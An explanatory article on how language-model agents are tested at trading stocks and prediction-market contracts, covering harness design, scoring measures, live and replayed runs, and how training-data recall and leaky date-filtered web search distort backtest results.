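# Live and replayed market tests of language-model agents in stock trading and prediction markets

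## How a trading test for language models works

A trading test gives a language model an account, a market and dated information, and measures how the account performs over days or months. The model, together with its instructions, tools such as web search and often a memory, forms an agent that repeatedly decides and acts. A second program, the harness, gives the agent information, carries out its orders and records the results. Most tests use stocks, sometimes with cryptocurrencies added, or prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the literature up to September 2026 and found 80 studies in which a system issued orders or portfolio choices and researchers then tested them in a real or simulated market.

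### The decision loop

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) built a harness that replays past stretches of the US stock market day by day. The agent starts with $100,000 and may hold at most ten stocks. After the close of every fifth trading day, the harness writes a prompt describing the state of the market, the agent's cash and holdings, and 56 large companies, each with its recent returns, some technical indicators and up to three headlines. The agent replies once with a list of orders. Each order buys a stock up to some share of the account, sells part of a holding, or moves a holding to a target weight. An empty list leaves the portfolio unchanged. The harness fills the orders at the next morning's opening prices, deducts costs and revalues the account as the replay continues. If it cannot parse a reply, it records the failure and keeps the portfolio unchanged for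 that step.

Revaluing an account means multiplying the units of each holding by its current price and adding up the results, cash included. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) describes a live test in which the agent replies with the percentage of the account to hold in each asset, and the harness works out the trades. Suppose an account holds $10,000 and the agent asks for 60% in a stock priced at $100 and 40% in cash. The harness buys 60 shares. If the stock rises to $105, the account is worth 60 × $105 + $4,000 = $10,300. If the agent then repeats its 60/40 answer, the harness sells a little over one share, because the stock has grown to more than 60% of the total.

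Tests differ in how often the agents act. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) called its agents every four hours, and an agent could consult many tools in a round before trading or declining to trade. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a cycle every 15 to 45 minutes on prediction markets. In each cycle, the harness fetched current prices, paid out on finished events, and assembled the account's state and recent history. The agent then searched the web, consulted its notes and made a decision. The harness checked each order against the account's limits, sent it to the exchange and recomputed the account's value.

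### Stocks and event contracts

An agent that buys a share of stock at $100 and sells it at $105 has made 5%. But a share has no final date on which its worth is settled, so a stock test has to stop on some day and value whatever the agent still holds at that day's price.

An event contract eventually ends, paying $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A buyer who pays 40 cents either gains 60 cents or loses 40, and breaks even on average if the event happens 40% of the time, so traders read a price of 40 cents as a probability of about 40%. Someone who puts the chance at 55% expects to gain 15 cents per contract, before fees. If a trader thinks the chance is only 30%, the better purchase is the opposite contract, which costs about 60 cents and pays $1 if the event does not happen. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, matches the two sides with each other. In the example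 in Kalshi's *How are prices determined?*, one user pays 70 cents for Yes, another pays 30 cents for No, and whoever is right receives the combined dollar. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule from the US derivatives regulator, puts trading on the exchanges the agency oversees at more than $25 billion in 2025.

A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices grew more accurate as the close approached. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small positive return. An agent that favored long shots would probably have lost money in that market even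 if its forecasts were no worse than the crowd's.

### Bid, ask and spread

In practice an asset has at least two prices, not the single price assumed so far. An order book lists the standing offers to buy and to sell at each price. The bid is the best price at which a trader can sell now, the ask is the best price at which a trader can buy now, and the spread is the difference between them.

Bürgi and colleagues give an example from May 7, 2025, six days before the release of US inflation figures for April. Kalshi had a contract that would pay $1 if consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% that month. The ask was 32 cents and the bid was 28, a spread of 4 cents. Only $33.60 worth of contracts was on sale at 32 cents, and anyone buying more would have had to pay 33 cents for the rest. A trader who accepts the offer at 32 cents is a taker. A trader who instead posts an offer to buy at 30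 cents is a maker, and gets a better price if somebody accepts but no contract if nobody does.

Zhang and colleagues value every open position at the bid, the price the agent could get for it immediately, so the spread lowers an agent's score as soon as it buys. If one of their agents had bought the inflation contract at 32 cents, the harness would have valued it at 28, a loss of one eighth before fees or any news. A harness that values positions at the last traded price, or halfway between bid and ask, would report a different figure for the same trade.

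### How the tests keep score

Return is the change in the account's value divided by its starting value. Drawdown is the account's fall from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak, and maximum drawdown is the largest such fall. An account that starts at $10,000, rises to $12,000, falls to $9,000, and finishes at $10,500 has a return of 5% and a maximum drawdown of 25%.

The Sharpe ratio sets return against risk. It takes the average return per period, subtracts what a riskless investment would have paid, and divides by the standard deviation of the returns:

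Sharpe ratio = (average return − riskless return) / standard deviation of returns

Steady gains produce a higher Sharpe ratio than the same gains made in leaps. The ratio can be positive even when an account loses money, because it uses the simple average of the returns while an account compounds them. If an account gains 50% one day and loses 50% the next, its average return is zero, but $100 has become $75. This happened in a test by Yu and colleagues, who ran 21 models from August 18 to October 24, 2025, on US stocks and on Polymarket, another prediction market. On Polymarket, their agent built on DeepSeek-R1 lost 13.19% of its money but had a slightly positive Sharpe ratio of 0.14.

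The Brier score describes a forecast, whereas these measures describe an account. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the measure for weather forecasts and summed the error over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the 0.09 becomes 0.18 on that scale.

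Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and the squared difference between forecast and outcome does this. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and forecasts 0.7 can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same forecaster says 1 instead, the expected score is 0.30, which is worse.

A good Brier score does not guarantee a profit. Suppose an agent correctly puts the chance of Yes in the inflation contract at 30%. Yes is then worth 30 cents and No is worth 70, so buying Yes at 32 cents or No at 72 loses 2 cents on average. The agent has no reason to buy either, because the market already agrees with it. Zhang and colleagues see this as the attraction of a trading test. A winning contract bought at 20 cents means the agent was right where the crowd was wrong, though a single such win may be luck, while one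 bought at 99 cents reveals almost nothing about the agent's skill.

### Why earlier trades matter later

Many forecasting tests ask a model separate questions and average the scores. *Foresight Arena* (2026), for instance, runs rounds in which every competing agent gets the same list of Polymarket questions. A bad answer lowers the score for that question but doesn't change the next question.

An agent's earlier trades affect what it can do later. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the account cannot be reset, and an agent carries its holdings from each round into the next. To move money from one position to a better one, it must first sell at the bid. Losses also reduce how much an agent can invest afterwards. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent $10,000 and allowed at most 15% of the account's value in any one market, or $1,500 at the start. An agent that loses 20% has $8,000 left, can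 put at most $1,200 in one market, and needs a 25% gain to get back to $10,000.

The agent must also revise its estimates at the right times. During the 2025 run by Yu and colleagues, Grok-3 put the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine that year at 0.15 on October 13 and at 0.22 on October 17. A one-off question would have captured only one of these estimates. An agent with a trading account must also decide whether its new estimate differs enough from the market price, which has also moved, to justify another trade.

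The market, however, does not react to the agent's trades. Yu and colleagues assume that their agents' orders are too small to move prices. This is reasonable for a few thousand dollars of Nvidia stock, but less reasonable for a contract with only $33.60 on offer.

Because of this carrying-forward, a ranking depends on the day it is checked. Zhao and colleagues ran agents built on Qwen3-Max, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 in several configurations from April 13 to May 13, 2026. In each of the four configurations where they tracked changes in rank by return, pairs of models swapped places between 19 and 29 times during the month.

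### Live runs and replays

The loop is the same for live and recorded prices. A live run tests the agent on events whose outcomes do not exist yet. A replay, which is one kind of backtest (a test of a trading strategy on past data), shows the agent recorded market data, and sometimes recorded news, in the original order. Researchers use five main designs.

| Design | How orders fill | Could the model already know the outcome? | Can one run it again? |
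|---|---|---|---|
| Live, real money | On the exchange | No | No |
| Live, on paper | Simulated, at current prices | No | No |
| Replay of a period after the training cutoff | Simulated, from recorded prices or order books | Not if the stated cutoff is correct | Yes |
| Replay of an older period | Simulated, from recorded prices | Yes | Yes |
| Replay of evidence recorded before the outcome | Simulated, from quotes saved at the time | Only if its training ran past the outcome | Yes |

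A model's training cutoff is the date on which its training data ends, according to its developer. Paper trading means trading with simulated money at real current prices.

Zhang and colleagues had their main group of six models trade with real money from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7 and a checkpoint of Grok 4.20. Yu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used paper trading, where the harness has to assume that someone would have taken the other side of an order. Testers can find that out only by trading with real money.

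In a live run, neither the test program nor the model can leak information about the future, because the future has not happened yet. But as Wang points out, each trading day happens only once. Two agents are comparable only if they traded on the same days, and a model released next year can never trade the days behind this year's ranking. The tester also cannot rerun an agent to see how much of its result was chance. This is a serious limitation because language models sample their answers, so the same agent can trade differently on the same data. Wang replayed three periods with six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. Runs of the same model that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. For comparison, the best and worst models in the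 2026 period were 8.7 points apart.

A replay makes such repetition possible. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) recorded Kalshi order books and trades for four events in January 2026, covering Bitcoin, New York weather and two football markets, and built a simulator that replays them in chronological order. Given the same files, settings and agent code with fixed seeds, the simulator is designed to produce the same run. Other agents could also trade the same recorded hours. They tried it with GPT-4.1 nano on January 25 and 26, calling the agent once for every five minutes of recorded time.

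But a replay can leak information about the future in two ways. The harness may let through something published after the moment of decision, which is look-ahead, or the model may have seen the outcome in its training data, which is contamination. Correct dates on the news address only look-ahead, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a critical review of 18 studies.

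Testing a model only on market data from after its training cutoff limits contamination but leaves a short period to replay, and that period is shorter for newer models. Wang's 2026 test period runs from January 2 to November 11. All of it falls after the July 2025 cutoff of Claude Haiku 4.5, but only the last four or five months fall after the June 2026 cutoff of Claude Haiku 5.5. Wang also included 2020 and 2022 because older periods include crashes and long declines that recent months may lack, though all six models have cutoffs later than both years.

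Replaying evidence recorded before the outcome is meant to keep some of a live run's protection against models already knowing the outcome. The tester saves the news, search results and quotes while the question is still open, instead of reassembling them from archives afterwards, and can then give the same file to any number of models. This prevents look-ahead because nothing in the file can postdate the decision. However, a model later trained on data that includes the outcome could still recall it from memory.

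## When the model has already read about the outcome

A harness might replay early 2020 and show the agent only the prices and headlines available before each decision. But a model whose training data runs into 2021 has read many times that shares crashed that March and then recovered. If the agent sells in February and buys back in late March, the tester cannot tell whether it judged the market well or remembered what happened. Training data includes articles written after the fact as well as the news of the time. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of articles that attribute Nvidia's 2023 surge to the AI boom.

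### Recalling a result and knowing the period

Language models can recall market history in detail. Li, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 2,000 market questions covering January 2022 to June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on March 15, 2022. Price answers within 1% earned full credit, and those within 3% earned half. Accuracy averaged 85% on prices, 90% on trends over weeks or months, and 93% on how shares had reacted to particular events.

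The same problem affects event contracts. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,300 Polymarket contracts that had resolved in 2023 and 2024. They told the models to use any genuine memory of the event. The models named an outcome from memory for about 70% of the contracts. Their Brier scores ranged from about 0.08 to 0.14, better than the roughly 0.21 from always forecasting the overall share of Yes outcomes. The memories were often rough. One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but dated the ceremony a week late. When a model misremembered the outcome itself, its forecast was usually poor, so contamination can also cost an agent money.

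An agent can profit from hindsight without recalling any particular price, because knowing about later events also helps. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes one case in which Qwen3.5-35B recalled a specific figure and one in which it drew on later events. Asked to estimate the basketball player Kevin Durant's next salary using only information from before June 23, 2019, the model answered $41.0 million a year. Its reasoning cited the contract Durant agreed a week after that date, worth $41.06 million a year. The model was also asked to rank five healthcare stocks on December 1, 2019 by their returns over the next six months. It ranked all five correctly, with Moderna first, and cited the COVID-19 outbreak and Moderna's vaccine, which nobody could have known about on that date. Knowing about both was enough to work out much of the ranking.

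*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested whether models were relying on the data they were given or on what they had already read about the period. Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data and asked for trading ideas, each with a predicted market direction. In one version, Jia kept the real data but moved the date by 66 months. Many of the models turned pessimistic when the false date fell in a crisis such as late 2008, even though the data came from another time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference in pessimism between crisis months and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false date than by the true one. The data cannot explain this, so the model was drawing on what it had read about the period around the false date.

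Llama 3.1 70B was better than chance at recalling which way the market moved in months before its training cutoff, but changing the date had no clear effect on its trading ideas. A quiz on past prices is therefore not enough to determine how much hindsight affects an agent's decisions.

### How far returns fall

Li, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect on returns by running five published trading agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) in two periods. All five used GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. The first period, April to September 2021, was well before the cutoff, and the second, July to December 2024, was well after it. The agents traded stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large US companies, and the market rose by similar amounts in both periods (13.79% and 13.35%).

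Every agent did much worse in the later period. Total returns fell by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem), and Sharpe ratios by between 51% and 62%. These are relative falls, so a 50% fall turns a return of 30% into 15%.

Two half-years with the same market return can differ in other ways, and picking winners may have been easier in 2021. The comparison would be stronger if it included a trading rule with no memory of the outcomes, to show how much harder 2024 was, if at all.

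Two other experiments in the same paper make memory a more likely cause. In the first, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the agents' inputs for ten large stocks between January 2022 and June 2023, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with a random one. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Agents that remembered what happened would be expected to ignore such changes, but so would agents that nearly always predict a rise.

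The second experiment is more direct, because the testers themselves put the outcomes into the models' training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B further on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which the training data covered. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen and from 55% to 77% for Llama. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth, so the extra training had made them worse at the actual task.

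### Telling the model to ignore what came later

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to assume that today is the date of the decision and to use nothing it learned about later events. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a benchmark that tests whether this works. It contains 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026, covering economic figures such as inflation and mortgage rates, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

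For each fact, the model must first pick the right value from a short list. A separate prompt lists each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing, so a single choice shows both the model's answer and whether it claims to know it. In another version, the model makes a prediction in the same format, and a last one adds an instruction to answer as of the end of the previous month.

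A model could often answer correctly without remembering anything, simply by assuming that nothing had changed. The knowledge score therefore excludes the 47% of numerical facts for which last month's value points to the right option. It also gives equal weight to rate rises, cuts and holds, because the Federal Reserve held rates in 78% of months. That leaves 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

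GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly but reported knowing only 38% of the full set. It was right on 61% of the facts it reported not knowing. GPT-4o also underreported its knowledge, with 50% correct and 20% reported as known, while Llama-3.3-70B slightly overreported its knowledge.

For example, GPT-5 said that it did not know Intel's closing price at the end of January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51. When told to assume that it was December 31, 2020, it again said that it did not know the outcome and predicted $55.51. One correct pick from four options could be luck, but GPT-5 picked correctly for 61% of all the facts it said it did not know, which is too often to be luck.

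With the dated instruction, the share of GPT-5's answers claiming prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed prior knowledge more often under the instruction, but its accuracy also stayed nearly the same. A backtest would have counted most of GPT-5's answers as very good forecasts.

Removing the facts that a model labels as known doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5 still got 75% of the remaining facts from before its knowledge cutoff right, compared with 33% of later facts. However, FinDendro makes recall easier than trading does, because it always includes the right value among the options, whereas an agent in a replay has to produce its own view of a stock.

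*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same remedy on 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It used nine models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, and the 120- and 20-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight model. Some questions had resolved before the earliest model cutoff and the rest after the latest. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics. Knowledge of elections and wars may be harder to suppress because they get far more coverage than company results.

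Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. When asked to reason step by step under the instruction, the three models trained specifically for reasoning (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) kept to the date limit in 98.8% of their written reasoning, but they had a larger remaining gap than the other models, 0.097 against 0.067.

The later questions may have been harder, so Li, Wang and colleagues compare the models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which they count as before DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both. This comparison depends on the cutoffs being right. Qian and colleagues found no published cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2, and they measured its knowledge of financial facts as ending in the same quarter as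 that of GPT-5, a close relative of GPT-5.1. The FinDendro result avoids this problem because it compares answers about the same facts with and without the instruction.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models reproduced old economic and financial values almost exactly. Neither instructions nor hiding identifying details prevented this.

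### Tracing leaks through the reasoning

Zhang, Chen and Stadie check the reasoning behind a forecast instead of relying on an instruction. Their method splits the reasoning into single factual claims and looks for the earliest date the public could have known each one. A claim has leaked if that date is later than the forecast date. The model's own dates are not reliable enough for this. For a question dated September 1, 2018, about whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, Qwen3.5-35B placed the settlement in late August, but it came on September 29.

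Some leaked claims hardly affect the forecast, so the method also weights each claim by how much it changes the forecast. It reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to measure this. The weight, called a Shapley value, is the average change in the forecast from adding the claim, taken over every order in which the claims could be added.

Take a forecast that rests on two claims, A and B. Suppose its score is 0 with neither claim, 0.4 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.5 with both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.35. B adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its weight is 0.15. The leak rate is the leaked part of the total weight, ignoring signs:

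Leak rate = sum of the weights of leaked claims / sum of all weights

If only A leaked, the rate is 0.35 / 0.50 = 70%.

The method also supports a filter, TimeSPEC. The model drafts a forecast using a date-limited web search, and a checker removes claims from after the forecast date. If the checker finds any, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the checker also examines. In a final call, the model forecasts from only the question and the approved claims.

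Zhang, Chen and Stadie compared TimeSPEC with a simple instruction about the date on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the cutoffs of Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. With only the instruction, the leak rates were 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0%. With TimeSPEC they were 1.8%, 1.0% and 0.8%, and the forecasts were about as accurate or better. The instruction alone gave leak rates of 0.2% to 0.6% on 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs, where the models had no outcome to remember.

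Leaks were much more common in a stock test. Qwen3.5-35B ranked 100 groups of five US stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, on a scale where random orderings average 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With the instruction alone, it scored 0.704 and had a leak rate of 26.0%. With TimeSPEC, it scored 0.613 and had a leak rate of 12.2%. The leak rate therefore fell by about half, and the model's advantage over chance fell by nearly half.

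A low leak rate is still weak evidence that a forecast doesn't rely on knowledge of the outcome. The weights only divide the difference between forecasting with all the claims and forecasting with none, so they miss any knowledge that the model uses without writing it down. Li, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such knowledge matters. The final forecast in TimeSPEC also comes from a model whose training data covers 2020. In the healthcare example, the filtered reasoning had a leak rate of zero and still ranked Moderna first, with the company's recovery in 2019 given as the reason. An analyst at the time might have made the same choice, but the model's choice could also have come from training data about the outcome, with the recovery added as an acceptable reason.

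### Testing only after the cutoff

The more dependable remedy is to use only events from after the model's training cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further and collects forecasts of US economic figures before their release, because telling a model to ignore later knowledge only partly works. For a replay, the tester needs to know when the model's knowledge ends.

Qian and colleagues estimate a model's knowledge cutoff from its answers. They set a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. For a model that scored 75% on those facts, the threshold would be 51%. They place the cutoff in the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. They also apply a similar rule to the share of facts the model reports knowing, and ask the model directly for its cutoff.

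| Model | Measured end of knowledge | End of claims to know | Cutoff given by the model | Cutoff given by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None found |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

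A model's measured knowledge usually ends before the cutoff date its developer states. In a separate test, Jia asked models to recall the market's direction month by month, which allowed seven comparisons with stated cutoffs. Measured knowledge ended three to eight months before the stated cutoff in five cases, matched it in one, and ended a month after it in one (GPT-5.4 mini). For GPT-5.5, measured knowledge ended in June 2025, and the stated cutoff was December 2025.

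Starting a backtest at the earlier, measured date to gain a few months would be risky. Llama-3.3-70B could not pick out month-end figures after mid-2021, but its training data ran to December 2023, so it had probably read that shares fell in 2022. Jia's experiment with false dates suggests that such knowledge can be enough to affect trading decisions. A tester who wants a clean period should use the later of the two dates and leave a margin. Developers may also publish more than one date. Anthropic gives one date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable and another for its training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Jia used February 2025, the reliable date, while Wang's stock replay used July 2025.

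The first drawback of this remedy is that it leaves a short sample, especially for the newest models. Comparing models shortens it further, as Li, Wang and colleagues point out, because the events must be new to every model in the comparison. A period chosen to fall after a model's cutoff may also include events covered in its training data. Jia treated the 17 months from February 2025 to June 2026 as falling after the cutoff, but Claude Sonnet 5's training data turned out to include information about the first nine.

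Models trained only on text from before a chosen date would allow much longer tests. Qian and colleagues tried three such families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. The models scored between 25% and 30% on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, which is about chance. They are too small to stand in for the models people want to test.

The second drawback is that a clean period stops being clean as newer models train on later data. Suppose a tester records the US stock market from October 1, 2024 to March 31, 2026. GPT-5 has a stated cutoff of September 2024, so all 18 months are clean for it. The tester then runs GPT-5.5 on the same recording.

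| Part of the recording | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to June 2025 (9 months) | After the cutoff | Before the stated cutoff, and inside measured knowledge |
| July to December 2025 (6 months) | After the cutoff | Before the stated cutoff, but past measured knowledge |
| January to March 2026 (3 months) | After the cutoff | After the cutoff |

If GPT-5.5 earns 20% over the 18 months and GPT-5 earns 10%, the newer model may be the better trader, or its training data may cover the first 15 months. Only the last three months allow a fair comparison, which is very little data for judging a trader. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a June 2026 cutoff, so none of the 18 months gives it a fair test. The tester can add new months, but must then run the older models on those months too, which is possible only while developers still offer those models.

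## Showing the agent only what was public at the time

Many agents search the web before they trade, so in a replay they can find the outcome even if it wasn't in the model's training data. Researchers usually use a date filter to try to limit search results to pages from before the decision. These filters let later information through so often that researchers have looked for replacements. Some screen every page, some search an archive of old pages, and some save search results while the question is still open.

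### Why date filters leak

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information, using 393 settled questions from Metaculus. For each question, the researchers searched Google with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, checked each page for information from after the opening date and found some in about a third of them. At least one page contained a strong clue to the outcome for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one contained the answer itself for 41% and 55%, respectively.

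One cause is that people update pages without changing their dates. A question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a database of missile launches that first went online in 2017, but its editors had kept adding launches through 2023. Another result was a 2016 article whose text was harmless, but the page also listed related articles, including one about a launch in December 2023.

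Other pages carry the wrong date. One marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Missing information can also hint at the answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the results included a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

Prices leak in the same way. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of historical Apple share prices. Search engines give the page an old date, but its table shows prices up to whatever day the reader requests. A stock replay can also leak later information without any search if it matches headlines to prices by calendar date and ignores the hour.

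*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent benefited from such a leak. On a simulated January 30, 2026, the agent was forecasting which country would win silver in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. It searched for the favorites with the Brave search engine, limited to pages dated that January. One result was dated January 9 but listed all three medalists from the race, which took place in February.

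Even a search that returns only old, unchanged pages can leak later information, because the engine ranks them using present-day information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with the results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may be genuine and correctly dated, but their high ranking suggests that the institute later became important. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect leakage but cannot prove it.

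These leaks have a large effect on scores. El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with only the clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that contained strong clues or the answer. Nearly all the benefit of searching on these questions therefore came from leaks. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because all 93 had at least one page with the answer.

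Using recent questions reduces the problem, because pages have had less time to change. Later information appeared in about 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022, but in 27% of those for questions from 2025.

### Screening every page

A tester can let the agent search today's web and try to remove leaks before the agent sees the results. In a system that Chai and colleagues published in June 2026, a language model checks every search result and page. This checker is given the answer to the question and removes anything that reveals it or is dated after the cutoff. On 61 past questions, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 with unrestricted search, and between 23 and 35 with the checker.

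Leakage may not explain all of that fall. A checker that knows the answer can remove a prediction made before the event because it turned out to be right. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a case in which the checker withheld a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement. An agent that sees only the mistaken predictions has a harder task than a forecaster had at the time.

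Paleka and colleagues point out that screening can also make the task too easy. If an article first suggested the wrong outcome and its editors later corrected it, the checker removes the corrected article, and the agent never sees the misleading version that a forecaster would have read.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used several precautions in a backtest on questions from October and November 2025. The agents, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, used date-filtered search, and a language model checked the results for later information. Data tools returned data only up to the forecast date, and the harness blocked the websites used to settle the questions. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that passed the first check. At that rate, an agent that reads 100 results for a question will see one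 or two leaks on average, and a single leak may be enough to reveal the answer.

### Recording evidence before the outcome

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, avoid the problem by searching while a question is still open and saving what comes back. They contrast two definitions of the evidence available at a given time:

Filtered later: E = {d ∈ S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t}

Recorded at the time: E = S_k(Q_t, W_t)

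E is the evidence given to the agent for a forecast at time t. W_t is the content of the web at that time, and W_T is its content at a later time T, after the outcome. S(Q, W_T) is the set of pages that a search S returns from the later web for the queries Q. The first definition of E keeps each page d in that set whose stated date is no later than t. The second uses the pages that the search service k returned for the queries Q_t, sent at time t. This definition needs no date filter, because any page returned at time t was already public.

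Suppose a website posts a preview of a football match on Friday and replaces it with a match report on Sunday, but leaves Friday's date on the page. A search on Monday that keeps only pages dated Friday or earlier will return the final score. It will also leave out team news that another website posted on Friday without a date, although anyone could have read it before the match. A search saved on Friday contains the preview and the team news as they appeared that day.

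Both errors would have been common in the material that Tao and colleagues collected. Only 37% of the documents had a publication date, and about 7% of those dates were later than the day of the search, typically because the page showed the date of an upcoming event.

Their first batch opened on September 14, 2026, and collection lasted 14 days. From 6,754 candidates on Kalshi and Polymarket, they chose 150 contracts that would close within two weeks. They excluded contracts priced below 10% or above 90%, those closing within 48 hours, and those with vague rules. They also took at most one contract per real-world event. Of the 150 contracts, 109 concern sports or culture.

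Every two days, a language model wrote up to four search queries for each question. One was for the rule and source that would settle the question, and another was for the latest news. The others were for how often similar events happen and reasons the likely outcome might not happen. The harness sent the queries to four search services. Serper returns Google's ranked results, Tavily and Parallel are designed for language-model agents, and Exa searches its own index by meaning rather than keyword. If a service's results left a gap, the model could send that service up to two more queries.

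Collection stopped before the event. Tao and colleagues marked late collections as missed and did not reconstruct them. They gathered 614 evidence states, each containing what the services returned for one question at one time. Together, these states contain about 131,000 search results.

Once the outcomes were known, the agents replayed the recordings offline. Each agent saw one service's results for a question in chronological order and gave a probability at each state. It carried forward its last forecast, its reasons and a set of short notes that it rewrote each time. The harness hid results that showed the market price so that the agent could not copy it.

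Tao and colleagues rank only models released before the batch opened, to exclude any that had learned the outcomes in training. This rule is stricter than relying on a stated training cutoff, and Paleka and colleagues recommend it because a model's weights cannot contain anything from after its release. The four ranked models came out between June 30 and September 10, 2026. A fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out on September 29, after the batch had resolved, so Tao and colleagues used it only as a check. When given no evidence, all five models scored worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, so none showed signs of knowing the outcomes.

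### Searching again after the outcome

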